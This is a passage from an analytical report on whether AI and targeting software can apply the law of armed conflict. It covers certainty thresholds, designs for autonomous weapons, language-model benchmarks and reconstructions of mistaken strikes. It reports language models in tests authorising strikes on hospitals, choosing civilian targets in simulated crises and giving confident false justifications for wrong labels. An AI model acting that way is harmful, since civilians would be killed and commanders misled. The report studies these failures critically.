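| 4 times | 80% | 0.5% |
| 20 times | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.02% |

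At 20 times, the software could wrongly flag only about one of the 980 civilians, instead of 49.

This arithmetic illustrates the stakes and is not the legal test. No treaty gives values for C and M. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the law contains no numerical standard for accuracy in recognising targets. An army that acted on alarms that just met the 95 per cent threshold would still attack one civilian for every 20 fighters.

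The formula also compares only firing and holding. Suppose the officer is 90 per cent sure that the men are ammunition carriers, and wrongly firing is still 20 times as bad as wrongly holding. If wrongly holding counts as a loss of 1, firing has an expected loss of 2 and holding 0.9, so holding is better, though it will probably let the carriers go. If another look would settle the question, it would be better still as long as the loss from the delay was less than 0.9. At 99.9 per cent certainty, that limit would fall to 0.02.

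Another look helps most when the officer is close to the threshold, because a small change in the evidence could change the decision. It is worth nothing if the officer would fire whatever it showed. Real checks seldom settle a question completely, so they are worth less than these figures.

### Confidence scores and repeated looks

The threshold is useful only if *p* is a real probability, and the software's confidence score may not be one. Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them until they match how often the software is right in tests. Without calibration, modern recognition software often gives scores that are too high.

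Software that is well calibrated in a test may be poorly calibrated over a town. If half the people in the test images were fighters, the correct score for an alarm from the software in the example would be 0.95. Over the town, the correct score for the same alarm would be 0.28, but the software would still report 0.95 unless someone corrected it for the smaller share of fighters. An officer using the 95 per cent threshold might then approve a strike on someone who was probably a civilian. Nobody knows the true share of fighters in a town at war, so the correction would be partly a guess.

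Software can also give a wrong label a high score when an object was missing from its training images. Designers can let it abstain, giving no label when the scores are too low or the image differs too much from the training images. When a decision-support system abstains, a person has to judge what the object is. An autonomous weapon that abstains has to hold fire if there is nobody to ask.

Software that abstained on one person in five would leave officers to judge 200 of the 1,000 people, or would leave some fighters alone. A rule that rejects only low-confidence labels would still accept an exhaust pipe confidently labelled as a rifle. A detector for unfamiliar images can help in that case, but it can also make mistakes.

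A second look would clear most of the wrongly flagged civilians if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first look's. It would flag about 18 of the 19 fighters again, but only two or three of the 49 civilians. About 88 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters, and a third such look would raise that to over 99 per cent.

Three pictures taken by a drone in three seconds are not independent checks, because the angle, the light and the software's training are the same for all three. Whatever made a pipe look like a rifle in one will probably do so in the others. If the software flagged all the same civilians each time, the chance that a flagged person was a fighter would never rise above 28 per cent. A target profile that requires a match in several successive frames removes brief errors but does little about persistent ones.

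Flying round to the other side of the truck or using a different kind of sensor would help more. An intercepted call about a delivery of mortar rounds would help more still, because it would not be wrong for the same reasons as the camera. The officer would have to check that the call was separate evidence, which it would not be if an analyst had decided that an ambiguous call was about ammunition only after seeing the drone's label.

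### What the law requires when doubt remains

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not state how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never fought as if any doubt prevented an attack, though the rule, read literally, would seem to require this. They report that the delegates who drafted the treaty in the 1970s did not settle how certain an attacker must be.

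Several states have since narrowed the rule. The United Kingdom applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt" and holds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. Norway's military manual calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, as the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). There is wide agreement, however, that speculation cannot justify an attack, so an officer could not approve a strike on the men merely because fighters sometimes use trucks.

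Some armies have adopted stricter wording as policy. In 2013 the United States required "near certainty" about both the target and the absence of harm to non-combatants for counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss regard this as a policy choice that went beyond what the law requires. A designer could not copy even this standard directly into software, because "near certainty" is not a number.

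In the duty to verify, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. According to Schmitt and Schauss, an attacker who is sure enough to treat the target as lawful must still use any feasible means of resolving doubt that is more than speculative. An officer who was 97 per cent sure about the truck, and could easily spare five minutes for another pass, would therefore have to order the pass, even though the simple threshold called for firing.

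Checks can take time, reveal an attack or put soldiers at risk. Schmitt and Schauss would excuse an attacker from a precaution only if the military disadvantage it was likely to cause was excessive compared with the civilian harm it might prevent. A small delay or a slight loss of surprise would rarely justify skipping a check before attacking five people who might be mechanics.

### The dispute over how much certainty is enough

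Schmitt and Schauss hold that the law allows more uncertainty the more valuable a target is, rather than setting a single threshold. In their formula, an attack is justified if the value of its desired effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. The chance of success depends on how likely it is that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the weapon will work, and that hitting the target will have the desired effect.

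A weapon aimed at a person is about as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels out. If killing a fighter is certain to achieve the desired effect, the formula reduces to the C / (C + M) threshold, where M is the value of that effect. If killing the fighter has only an even chance of achieving it, perhaps because another driver could deliver the rounds, the threshold in the earlier example rises from about 95 to 98 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss stress that commanders should not use the formula as a calculation, because nobody can measure the values precisely.

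The formula could also allow an officer to attack someone who is probably a civilian. If the target's value were four times the harm of a mistake, the threshold would fall to a 20 per cent chance that the person is a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on speculation, but a 20 per cent chance founded on good intelligence is more than speculation. Schmitt had earlier supported a higher minimum. In Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), he recalls that he and two other scholars urged the Pentagon in 2016 to presume civilian status whenever most of the evidence pointed that way.

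Adil Haque, the legal philosopher who would allow only clearly proportionate attacks, also sets a minimum standard of evidence for treating someone as a target. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the danger. A soldier who sees three armed men who pose no immediate threat must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If the men seem about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief is enough.

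Haque's main reason is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill an innocent person. With one life at stake on each side, the simple formula would allow an attack at any level of certainty above 50 per cent, but he would require more. Schmitt and Schauss object that he brings in ideas from outside the law. However, their own formula requires a value for a mistaken killing, which the treaty does not supply, so anyone using it would have to make a moral judgement like Haque's.

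Geoffrey Corn, an American legal scholar, proposes fixed levels of certainty borrowed from US law on searches and arrests. Enemy soldiers and military equipment would need only reasonable suspicion, and objects that are normally civilian would need probable cause. For civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities, attackers would need a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the civilians were more likely than not to be taking part. These levels are clearer than a sliding scale, but they would allow a strike on the men at the tailgate if the attacker was 51 per cent sure they were taking part.

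Haque's minimum seems the safer guide for an officer looking at the truck. Commanders tend to overrate the value of their targets, and on a sliding scale an inflated value would both lower the certainty needed to treat the men as fighters and raise the number of bystanders' deaths that seemed proportionate. A fixed minimum limits the first effect.

The 2015 edition of the US Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guidance for its forces, departed from the treaty by denying that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A 2023 amendment requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

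Under the amended text, commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023) that the law does not prevent timely decisions, even in high-intensity conflicts. The amendment therefore matters most when information is scarce. If the drone has shown only five men and a truck, the officer must start by treating them as civilians.

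Nasu and Watts think the amendment's presumption of civilian status goes further than the treaty, which requires treating someone as a civilian only in cases of doubt. They worry that soldiers will hesitate, and ask whether the presumption would stop a soldier even from aiming or preparing to fire. Schmitt welcomes the amendment but accepts it could make US forces too cautious, and he hopes training and rules of engagement will reduce that risk.

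### When waiting is cheap and when it costs lives

The harm done by waiting depends on what is happening at the time. If the truck is up on a jack and the mortar is silent, a 20-minute wait uses little more than the drone's battery power. In that time the men may unload the crate and reveal exhaust pipes, or they may drive to the mortar, which would resolve much of the doubt and might also take the truck away from the clinic. But waiting can also make a strike more dangerous, for instance if patients start leaving the clinic.

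Waiting is more dangerous when the mortar is firing on the evacuation road. A ten-minute delay could then lead to several deaths, but only if hitting the truck would stop the firing during those ten minutes. If the crew already has 50 rounds beside the mortar, destroying the next delivery will not protect the ambulances now on the road. The officer could stop the ambulances for a while, or strike the mortar itself if its surroundings allowed. Either step would reduce the risk of taking longer to find out who the men are.

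Using an uncrewed observer changes the risk of waiting more directly. Suppose a soldier near the workshop sees one of the men raise a long tube towards him. If it is a rocket launcher, the soldier may die unless he shoots first. Under the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, urgency and danger to an attacker's own forces affect how much certainty is reasonable. If the man points the tube at a drone with no friendly troops nearby, holding fire risks only the drone.

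The soldier might consider wrongly holding fire as bad as wrongly firing, in which case the simple formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent. If losing the drone were a hundredth as bad as killing a mechanic, the threshold would be 99 per cent. A drone can also make checks that would be too dangerous for a soldier, such as flying low to look inside the crate. The facts that excuse a soldier's quick decision may therefore not excuse the drone's operator.

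This argument is weaker when the drone is protecting people. If a patrol is approaching the workshop and depends on the drone for warning, soldiers could die if it is lost. An officer may be able to halt the patrol while the drone takes another look, but not if the patrol is already under fire. The drone's battery also limits how long it can wait, though a second drone, if available, could take over.

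The operator of a loitering munition that cannot land will lose it whether or not it strikes, which adds pressure to strike before its power runs out. The US manual does allow commanders to consider the time, money and other resources a precaution would take. But the price of one munition is a poor reason to accept more doubt about whether five men are mechanics, and a low battery is not evidence that they are fighters.

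## Why understanding a situation is hard to write into software

An officer who decides to watch the truck for ten more minutes has recognised the truck, but has also noticed the clinic, realised that a long crate could matter to the mortar, and guessed that the truck's next move may show what the crate holds. This is situational understanding, which means knowing what is present in a scene, what it means and how it is likely to develop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats understanding context as a legal requirement for the weapon itself, while Wood would require it of the people who use the weapon. But if those people leave a judgement to software, the software has to supply whatever understanding the judgement needs.

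### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots keep track of events around them, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

Perceiving the situation in the town means finding the truck, the men, the crate and the clinic. Comprehending it means connecting them with each other and with facts from elsewhere. For example, if the mortar has been firing since dawn, it may be short of rounds, and a crate of that length could hold them. Projecting means predicting that the truck will pass the clinic on its way to the mortar, or that patients will come out when the clinic closes at noon.

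Software that overlooks the clinic will misjudge everything that depends on it. But software could also label every object correctly and still fail to connect the crate with the mortar. Judging whether the men are fighters is mostly a matter of comprehension, while the proportionality rule requires the attacker to project both the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage.

### Arkin's ethical governor

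The American roboticist Ronald Arkin hoped that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he described an "ethical governor" that sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon that would carry it out. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor receives the proposed strike, sensor reports, and a set of constraints that people have coded from the law and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. It blocks the strike if the strike would break any prohibition or if no order requires force. If the strike passes both checks, the governor compares the available weapons and firing positions to find the combination that achieves the objective with the least civilian harm. It then permits or refuses the strike.

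Arkin and his colleagues tested a governor, software that checks whether an attack is permitted, in a simulation where a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a constraint protected sites of that kind. The logic worked, but the simulation had already supplied the facts that the place was a cemetery and the people were fighters.

Nobody supplies the governor with those facts over the town. It may permit a strike if the recognition software reports "enemy supply truck", but the same code will block the strike if the report is "civilian truck". The governor can estimate blast effects, which is a limited form of projection, but it depends on other software for perception and on its programmers for comprehension.

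Arkin's governor does use rules that people can read. Engineers could check that it never lets through a strike labelled as prohibited, which they cannot easily do with a neural network. Arkin had narrow missions in mind, such as clearing a building or guarding a demilitarised zone, where programmers have a better chance of foreseeing the relevant facts.

### The commander's targeting cycle as a program

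A more ambitious design from 2022 covers all of a commander's work. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers started from the targeting cycle that NATO and US forces use. A commander analyses the goals, analyses possible targets, compares weapons, matches them to targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. They asked which legal tests belong to each step and what information each test needs.

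In their system, neural networks, or similar software that learns from data, use intelligence about the situation to list possible attacks. They predict the possible results of each attack, with probabilities, and score those results for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). Explicit rules then remove any attack that breaks a treaty, doesn't meet the commander's goals or fails a test of proportionality or precaution. The system outputs the remaining attacks, with the most advantageous first.

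The proportionality test divides harm by advantage and compares the result with a threshold, *p*. An attack is lawful if

IH / MA ≤ *p*.

An earlier estimate gave 3.6 deaths for a strike on the truck. With an invented advantage score of 12 and an invented threshold of 0.5, the ratio of deaths to advantage is 0.3, so the strike passes. If someone reports that the mortar's crew has fled and the truck's advantage score falls to 1, the ratio rises to 3.6 and the strike fails.

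Another rule, meant to minimise civilian harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. It can select the more harmful of two attacks. A small munition with a harm of 1 death and an advantage of 4 has a ratio of 0.25, while a large one with a harm of 2 deaths and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2, so the rule selects the large munition. A commander might lawfully make the same choice, but would have to decide that the extra advantage justified the extra death. Holding fire for ten minutes, which causes no harm and gains no advantage yet, has no ratio because zero divided by zero is undefined.

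Human annotators would look at many possible results of attacks and score each one for every value at stake, such as military advantage or civilian life. The software would learn to predict those scores, so it would reproduce whatever the annotators believed about the worth of a mortar. The design doesn't say what *p* should be, and the experts who were asked about the headquarters would not have agreed on it.

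Kwik and colleagues do not claim that anyone could build the system today. They concede that telling fighters from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect earlier success with tasks such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. Separating the two parts would let an investigator see which tests a strike had passed and with what numbers, but the investigator might still be unable to find out why the neural network had given the truck a 12.

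*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a method for weighing ethical considerations and tests it on an imaginary autonomous weapon. It assumes that the weapon has trustworthy target recognition and reliable scores for proportionality. Those assumptions are fair for testing the method, but an officer looking at the truck does not already know what it is or whether striking it would be proportionate.

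### A machine that only refuses

In 2018, two Australian researchers, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, proposed a much narrower "minimally-just" design. People choose the target, and the weapon checks its own sensor data for anything it must not hit, such as a red cross or people who are clearly surrendering. If it finds one, it breaks off the attack; otherwise, the attack goes ahead as ordered.

The machine only has to recognise a short list of things whose meaning its designers have already settled, so it never has to work out whether the truck is a military objective. If it wrongly stops an attack, a target is missed, and if it wrongly allows one, the result is no worse than with an ordinary weapon, provided officers do not approve riskier strikes because they count on the machine to stop them.

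The software can stop a strike only if it detects a sign on its list. Suppose officers mistakenly approve 100 strikes on medical sites, 40 of the sites display an emblem, and the software detects nine in ten emblems. It would stop 36 strikes and let 64 go ahead. Stopping those 36 would be well worth doing, but the 64 would include the strike on the clinic in a cellar with no emblem. The software would also not stop a strike that would kill five mechanics beside a truck, because mechanics who go on working show none of the signs it looks for.

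### Agents built on language models

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, and many of these models now accept images too. Such a model may connect a crate, a mortar and a clinic even though no programmer has written a rule about them. An agent is a system that lets the model plan steps and pass instructions to other programs.

Citing an account in Wired, Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that Scout AI, an American start-up, demonstrated such agents at a closed test in central California. Someone typed a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and assigned parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them found an unarmed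 truck and blew it up. No person intervened during the mission.

The company's chief technology officer, Collin Otis, said the software is designed to work within defined rules of engagement. The account does not explain how those rules enter the system, how many attempts the company made, or whether anything at the site was meant to be spared. The demonstration is good evidence that language models can divide up a mission and coordinate machines, but almost no evidence that they could tell which truck to leave alone. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably, and the company expected to need at least another year of development.

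Software can misjudge a situation because it misperceives what is there. In a simulated game in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three language models that accept images directed defending drones against approaching ones, some hostile and some civilian. Each model misread at least one of the look-alikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed a civilian drone as hostile and cited its propeller guards, which are common on drones flown near people. These examples were selected, so they do not give an error rate, but they show that a model can offer a fluent reason for a wrong label.

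| Design | Perceiving | Comprehending | Projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Relies on other software to find the truck and the clinic | Applies meanings that people coded in advance | Estimates civilian harm for each weapon |
| Targeting-cycle system | Learned software reports what is there | Scores learned from human annotators, then explicit legal tests | Predicts the results of each possible attack |
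| Refusal-only weapon | Looks for emblems, surrender and similar signs | A fixed list of things to spare | None |
| Language-model agents | Read images and reports, with errors | Can connect facts that nobody linked beforehand, but unreliably | Can describe likely developments, but nobody has shown how often they are right |

### What tests of language models measured

Researchers have tested language models on the law of armed conflict mostly by giving them written descriptions of situations. Whoever writes the description has already perceived the situation and has usually chosen which facts matter.

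The easiest of these tests are exams. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, and the lowest published score was 81.1 per cent. Guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent.

One sample question describes a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Annotators also removed questions whose answer they disagreed on. This makes the test fairer but removes the kind of case where an officer would most want help.

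Models also tend to refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to draw out violations, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best more than 98 per cent. But an officer who wrongly believes the truck is carrying ammunition will ask about an enemy supply truck, and nothing in that request would prompt a refusal.

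Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the officer's problem in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a course of action. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which other language models used to mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 per cent. Three small models of the kind that could run on a laptop in the field complied at between 31 and 38.5 per cent. When the researchers compressed the small models further to save memory, compliance fell as low as 7.5 per cent.

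Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues found that models that identified more of the legal constraints also broke fewer of them, and concluded that the main cause of violations was failing to notice that a constraint applied.

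They then deleted parts of each scenario. The tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for the missing facts. If information about terrain and civilians was gone but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. Contradictory reports lowered quality more than missing information did, and the same model scored 0.48 with 40 per cent of the facts contradicted. The scale covers targets, forces, timing and the survival of friendly troops but not civilians, so it does not show how many more violations the gaps would have caused.

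The marking has weaknesses. Three of the tested models also served as judges, and on a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that a model's plans usually matched the lawyers' checklists, in scenarios that included most of the information the model needed.

A model may choose to strike a civilian target even when the target is correctly labelled. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated international crises in which one model played all six countries for 14 turns. The list of possible actions included explicitly named strikes on a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Such strikes were a small share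 of the models' actions. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Drinkall had assigned casualty values to strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

That was a game between governments, with older models and a fixed menu, so its percentages do not carry over to a single call for fire. The hospital strikes are still troubling, because the models did not have to recognise anything. All the models in these tests have stronger successors, which may well score higher. But a higher score on a written scenario would not show how a model performs when it starts from the drone's picture.

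### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

DARPA (2024), the agency behind the URSA programme, awarded seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to measure numerically how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme does not build weapons or write algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

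In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down systematically into parts they could quantify. One example of this approach is *REBAR*, a benchmark by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), several of whom are from Kitware, one of the seven ASIMOV contractors. It divides five principles of responsible AI into 135 things that a simulation can record. The simulation runs a drone through thousands of variations of a mission and scores each one.

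Their example for recognising vehicles rates ethical difficulty from 10 to 100, based on the hours until solar noon, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. A run is rated only as difficult as its easiest factor. The drone passes if it detects the vehicle in half the frames that show it, with a confidence score above 0.35.

The truck by the workshop, seen at noon in clear weather from a low altitude, would score 10 on this scale, the lowest difficulty. The scale measures how hard the truck is to see, but the officer's difficulty is in working out what the truck is for. Diller and colleagues let users change the factors, and their simulations can also vary the number of bystanders. Someone could add a factor for ambiguous status, but would then have to rate how ambiguous the five men's status is from 10 to 100.

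### Obstacles that better models could and could not remove

Some legal terms are clear in ordinary cases but uncertain at the edges, which philosophers of law call open texture. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but perhaps not a toy car. "Medical unit" plainly covers the clinic, and less plainly the back room of the workshop, where a nurse has been treating wounded people since last night. A better model could find the arguments on both sides and warn the officer that the case is disputed, but it could not find the answer, because states have not settled on one. A model that always gave the same answer would in effect create a rule that no state had agreed to.

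A programmer can list clinics, schools and ambulances, but not everything that might matter. A truck, for example, could be propping up a damaged wall with people behind it, or be the only vehicle able to tow a clinic's generator. Language models should help most with this problem, because their training text covers far more situations than any list. Li and colleagues found that models which reasoned step by step before answering complied with the law 3.8 percentage points more often on average, apparently because they were more likely to mention legal constraints. Further progress seems likely, but nobody could show that a model had accounted for everything that mattered.

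Other facts lie outside the sensor's view. Better software will not reveal what is in a closed crate from a picture of its lid, or whether the families who came to the workshop two days ago are still inside. A better model could flag the missing information and request it, but somebody would still have to go and look. The models in Li and colleagues' test tended to fill the gap with a simpler judgement instead, though developers could probably train much of that tendency away.

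Enemies can learn which cues the software uses. If ammunition carriers start wearing mechanics' overalls and driving when mechanics do, those cues stop working. Retrained software might detect differences that the carriers had overlooked, until they corrected those too. When the imitation is good enough, the image contains no difference for any model to detect, and software that flags people in overalls more readily will endanger the real mechanics.

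Training labels are scarce and open to dispute. Each scenario in Li and colleagues' test took three to five hours of checking and expert annotation. The full set of 136 took between 408 and 680 hours, and is still far too small to train a model on. More funding could pay for more scenarios, and better models need fewer examples. But an army that strikes a truck may never learn whether the people it killed were mechanics, so its records will contain wrong labels that nobody can correct. Where experts disagree, collecting more labels would describe their disagreement in more detail without resolving it.

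### Suchman's argument and the replies to it

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied people's use of intelligent machines for decades, has argued to diplomats in Geneva that these problems come from the nature of rules. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) begins with how soldiers follow orders. No order can describe every situation in which it will apply, so whoever issues it relies on the soldier to recognise whether it was meant for the present situation. This vagueness makes orders useful in conditions that nobody foresaw.

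Suchman argues that a machine's designers must specify unambiguously the conditions under which a rule applies. The law of war does not provide such a specification. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, and no one can turn that definition into a recognition algorithm. Sensors can sort what they detect into categories, but deciding whether a category fits a particular case requires the judgement that the rule left to the soldier. Suchman concludes that this judgement cannot be put into code, and that weapons which choose human targets on their own should be prohibited.

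She also distinguishes between whether a program does what its specification says, which engineers can test, and whether the specification suits the situations the program will meet. Engineers can't establish the second in a simulation, and they can't run repeated trials under real conditions when each failure may kill someone. The ethical governor's code, for example, could work perfectly in a town where its constraints left out a decisive fact.

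Language models weaken part of the argument. They do not work from explicit rules, and they can apply a vague instruction to a case nobody described in advance. Suchman anticipated learning systems and replied that they still depend on data in a specified format, but this is less true of a model that reads ordinary prose and pictures. Her 2016 statement that there was no evidence of progress would be hard to defend today, given how the large models did on Li and colleagues' scenarios. But the people who wrote those scenarios had already picked out of a confused scene most of the facts a lawyer would want. No published test described here shows a model picking out such facts from drone video of an inhabited town.

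The best reply to Suchman is that, although machines lack general understanding, not every weapon needs it. Wood gives the example of a weapon used in an empty desert, and Kwik and colleagues give the example of one that operates only under water. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which deals with defences against drones, similarly argues that distinction need not be required of the software alone, without regard to the setting in which people use it. Galliott and Scholz go further, with a machine that leaves the choice of target entirely to people.

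Suchman can grant much of this reply. She accepts that machines may discriminate well in narrowly constrained circumstances, and she excludes from her argument defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed threats. But she denies that combat stays within such limits, especially when opponents are trying to violate the machine's assumptions. The reply therefore holds for a stretch of sea only while there is no civilian traffic on it.

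Galliott and Scholz's design lets an attack continue unless the machine recognises a reason to stop, so its protection depends on recognising every such reason. A machine could instead hold fire unless it recognised one of a few unmistakable objects, such as a tank. It would then leave trucks, crates and people alone without needing to understand what it was seeing. But if the tank were parked 80 metres from a clinic, somebody would still have to judge whether an attack would be proportionate.

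## How well trained people judge the same scenes

An army deciding whether to leave any of these judgements to a machine has to compare the machine with the people who make them now. Trained people also misjudge scenes, sometimes after watching them for hours. Investigators have reconstructed four strikes that followed such mistakes, in enough detail to show what the people who asked for the strikes believed, what they could see and what they did not know.

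### The fuel tankers at Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to siphon the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes in detail what followed.

The base's commander, whom the court calls Colonel K., believed that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Video from an aircraft showed the tankers, other vehicles and numerous people, but the pilots could not tell the Taliban from civilians because they dressed alike. K. relied on an informant, whom his staff contacted at least seven times and who said that no civilians were there. The informant seemed reliable because his description matched the video, but the video could not show whether any of the people were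 civilians.

When the first aircraft ran low on fuel, K. obtained two more by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which they were not. The new pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. K. refused and ordered the strike, though he chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. Two 500-pound bombs fell at 1.49 a.m.

K. would presumably have decided differently if he had known that villagers, including children, were collecting fuel. The insurgents had invited them. A low pass by the aircraft might have driven the villagers away, and the tankers could not have gone anywhere in the meantime. German prosecutors thought a warning could have let the fighters escape, and they considered the strike lawful. A German parliamentary commission concluded that K. should not have ordered the strike but found his decision understandable.

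Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan presidential inquiry counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. The parliamentary commission found reports of between 14 and 142 deaths in total. The fire had burned many bodies beyond recognition, and local custom ruled out exhumation.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the same city. The fullest source is United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). A US special forces commander on the ground requested the strike, speaking to the crew through a controller trained to direct aircraft. He believed the target was a Taliban-held government compound that Afghan troops were about to clear. Neither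 he nor the controller could see it.

The crew entered the coordinates they had received and found an empty field. The aircraft had taken defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether it was the target, and the commander said it was after consulting the Afghans. The crew saw nine men walking about and no hostile acts, but when the navigator mentioned the men, the controller immediately called them hostile on the grounds that the Taliban held the compound.

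Later, with the aircraft directly overhead, a crew member entered the coordinates again and found the real target. When the crew then asked what the target looked like, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. This roughly fitted the hospital, so the crew went back to it. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". After watching for 68 minutes, they fired 211 rounds in half an hour.

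The crew would not have attacked if they had known the building was a hospital. MSF and staff at several US headquarters knew, and the site had been on the no-strike list for almost a year. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew had no ready access to the list. They had taken off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing material, and a communications system had failed on the way.

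Staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) began alerting officials at 2.19 a.m., 11 minutes after the firing started, but the ground commander did not stop it until 2.38. Investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later counted 42, including 14 of its staff. The later figure is probably more complete, though the US military had not independently verified it.

### Al-Jadida, 2017

On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing on Iraqi troops from the second floor of a house in Mosul's al-Jadida district. Iraqi observers saw them and requested a strike, and their commanders passed the request to a coalition centre in Erbil. The approver there chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse, expected the damage to stay on the second floor, and believed that only the snipers were at risk in the house.

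At least 101 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors of the house at a neighbour's invitation. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Brigadier General Matthew Isler, 2017) found that neither the Iraqi observers, who had been watching the area for three days, nor coalition aircraft had seen them go in. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored in the house, more than four times the amount in the bomb itself, and the house collapsed.

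Nearby residents and the fighters knew about the civilians. The fighters had told a man next door to move his family out by that morning. Isler concluded that the approver could not have predicted the civilians or the explosives. That seems fair for the explosives but is less clear for the civilians, because coalition aircraft had seen fighters driving families out of their homes in the district, and those families had to shelter somewhere. Nobody could have worked out from this that they were in this particular house, but it was a reason to be less confident that a building that looked empty was empty.

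Isler put the toll at 105 civilians, including four in a neighbouring house, with 36 more people unaccounted for. In *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike*, Garamone (2017) reports that an Iraqi investigation agreed about the explosives. The US military's *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022) includes claims of 230 to 520 deaths that the monitoring group Airwars had gathered from residents and the press.

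### Kabul, 2021

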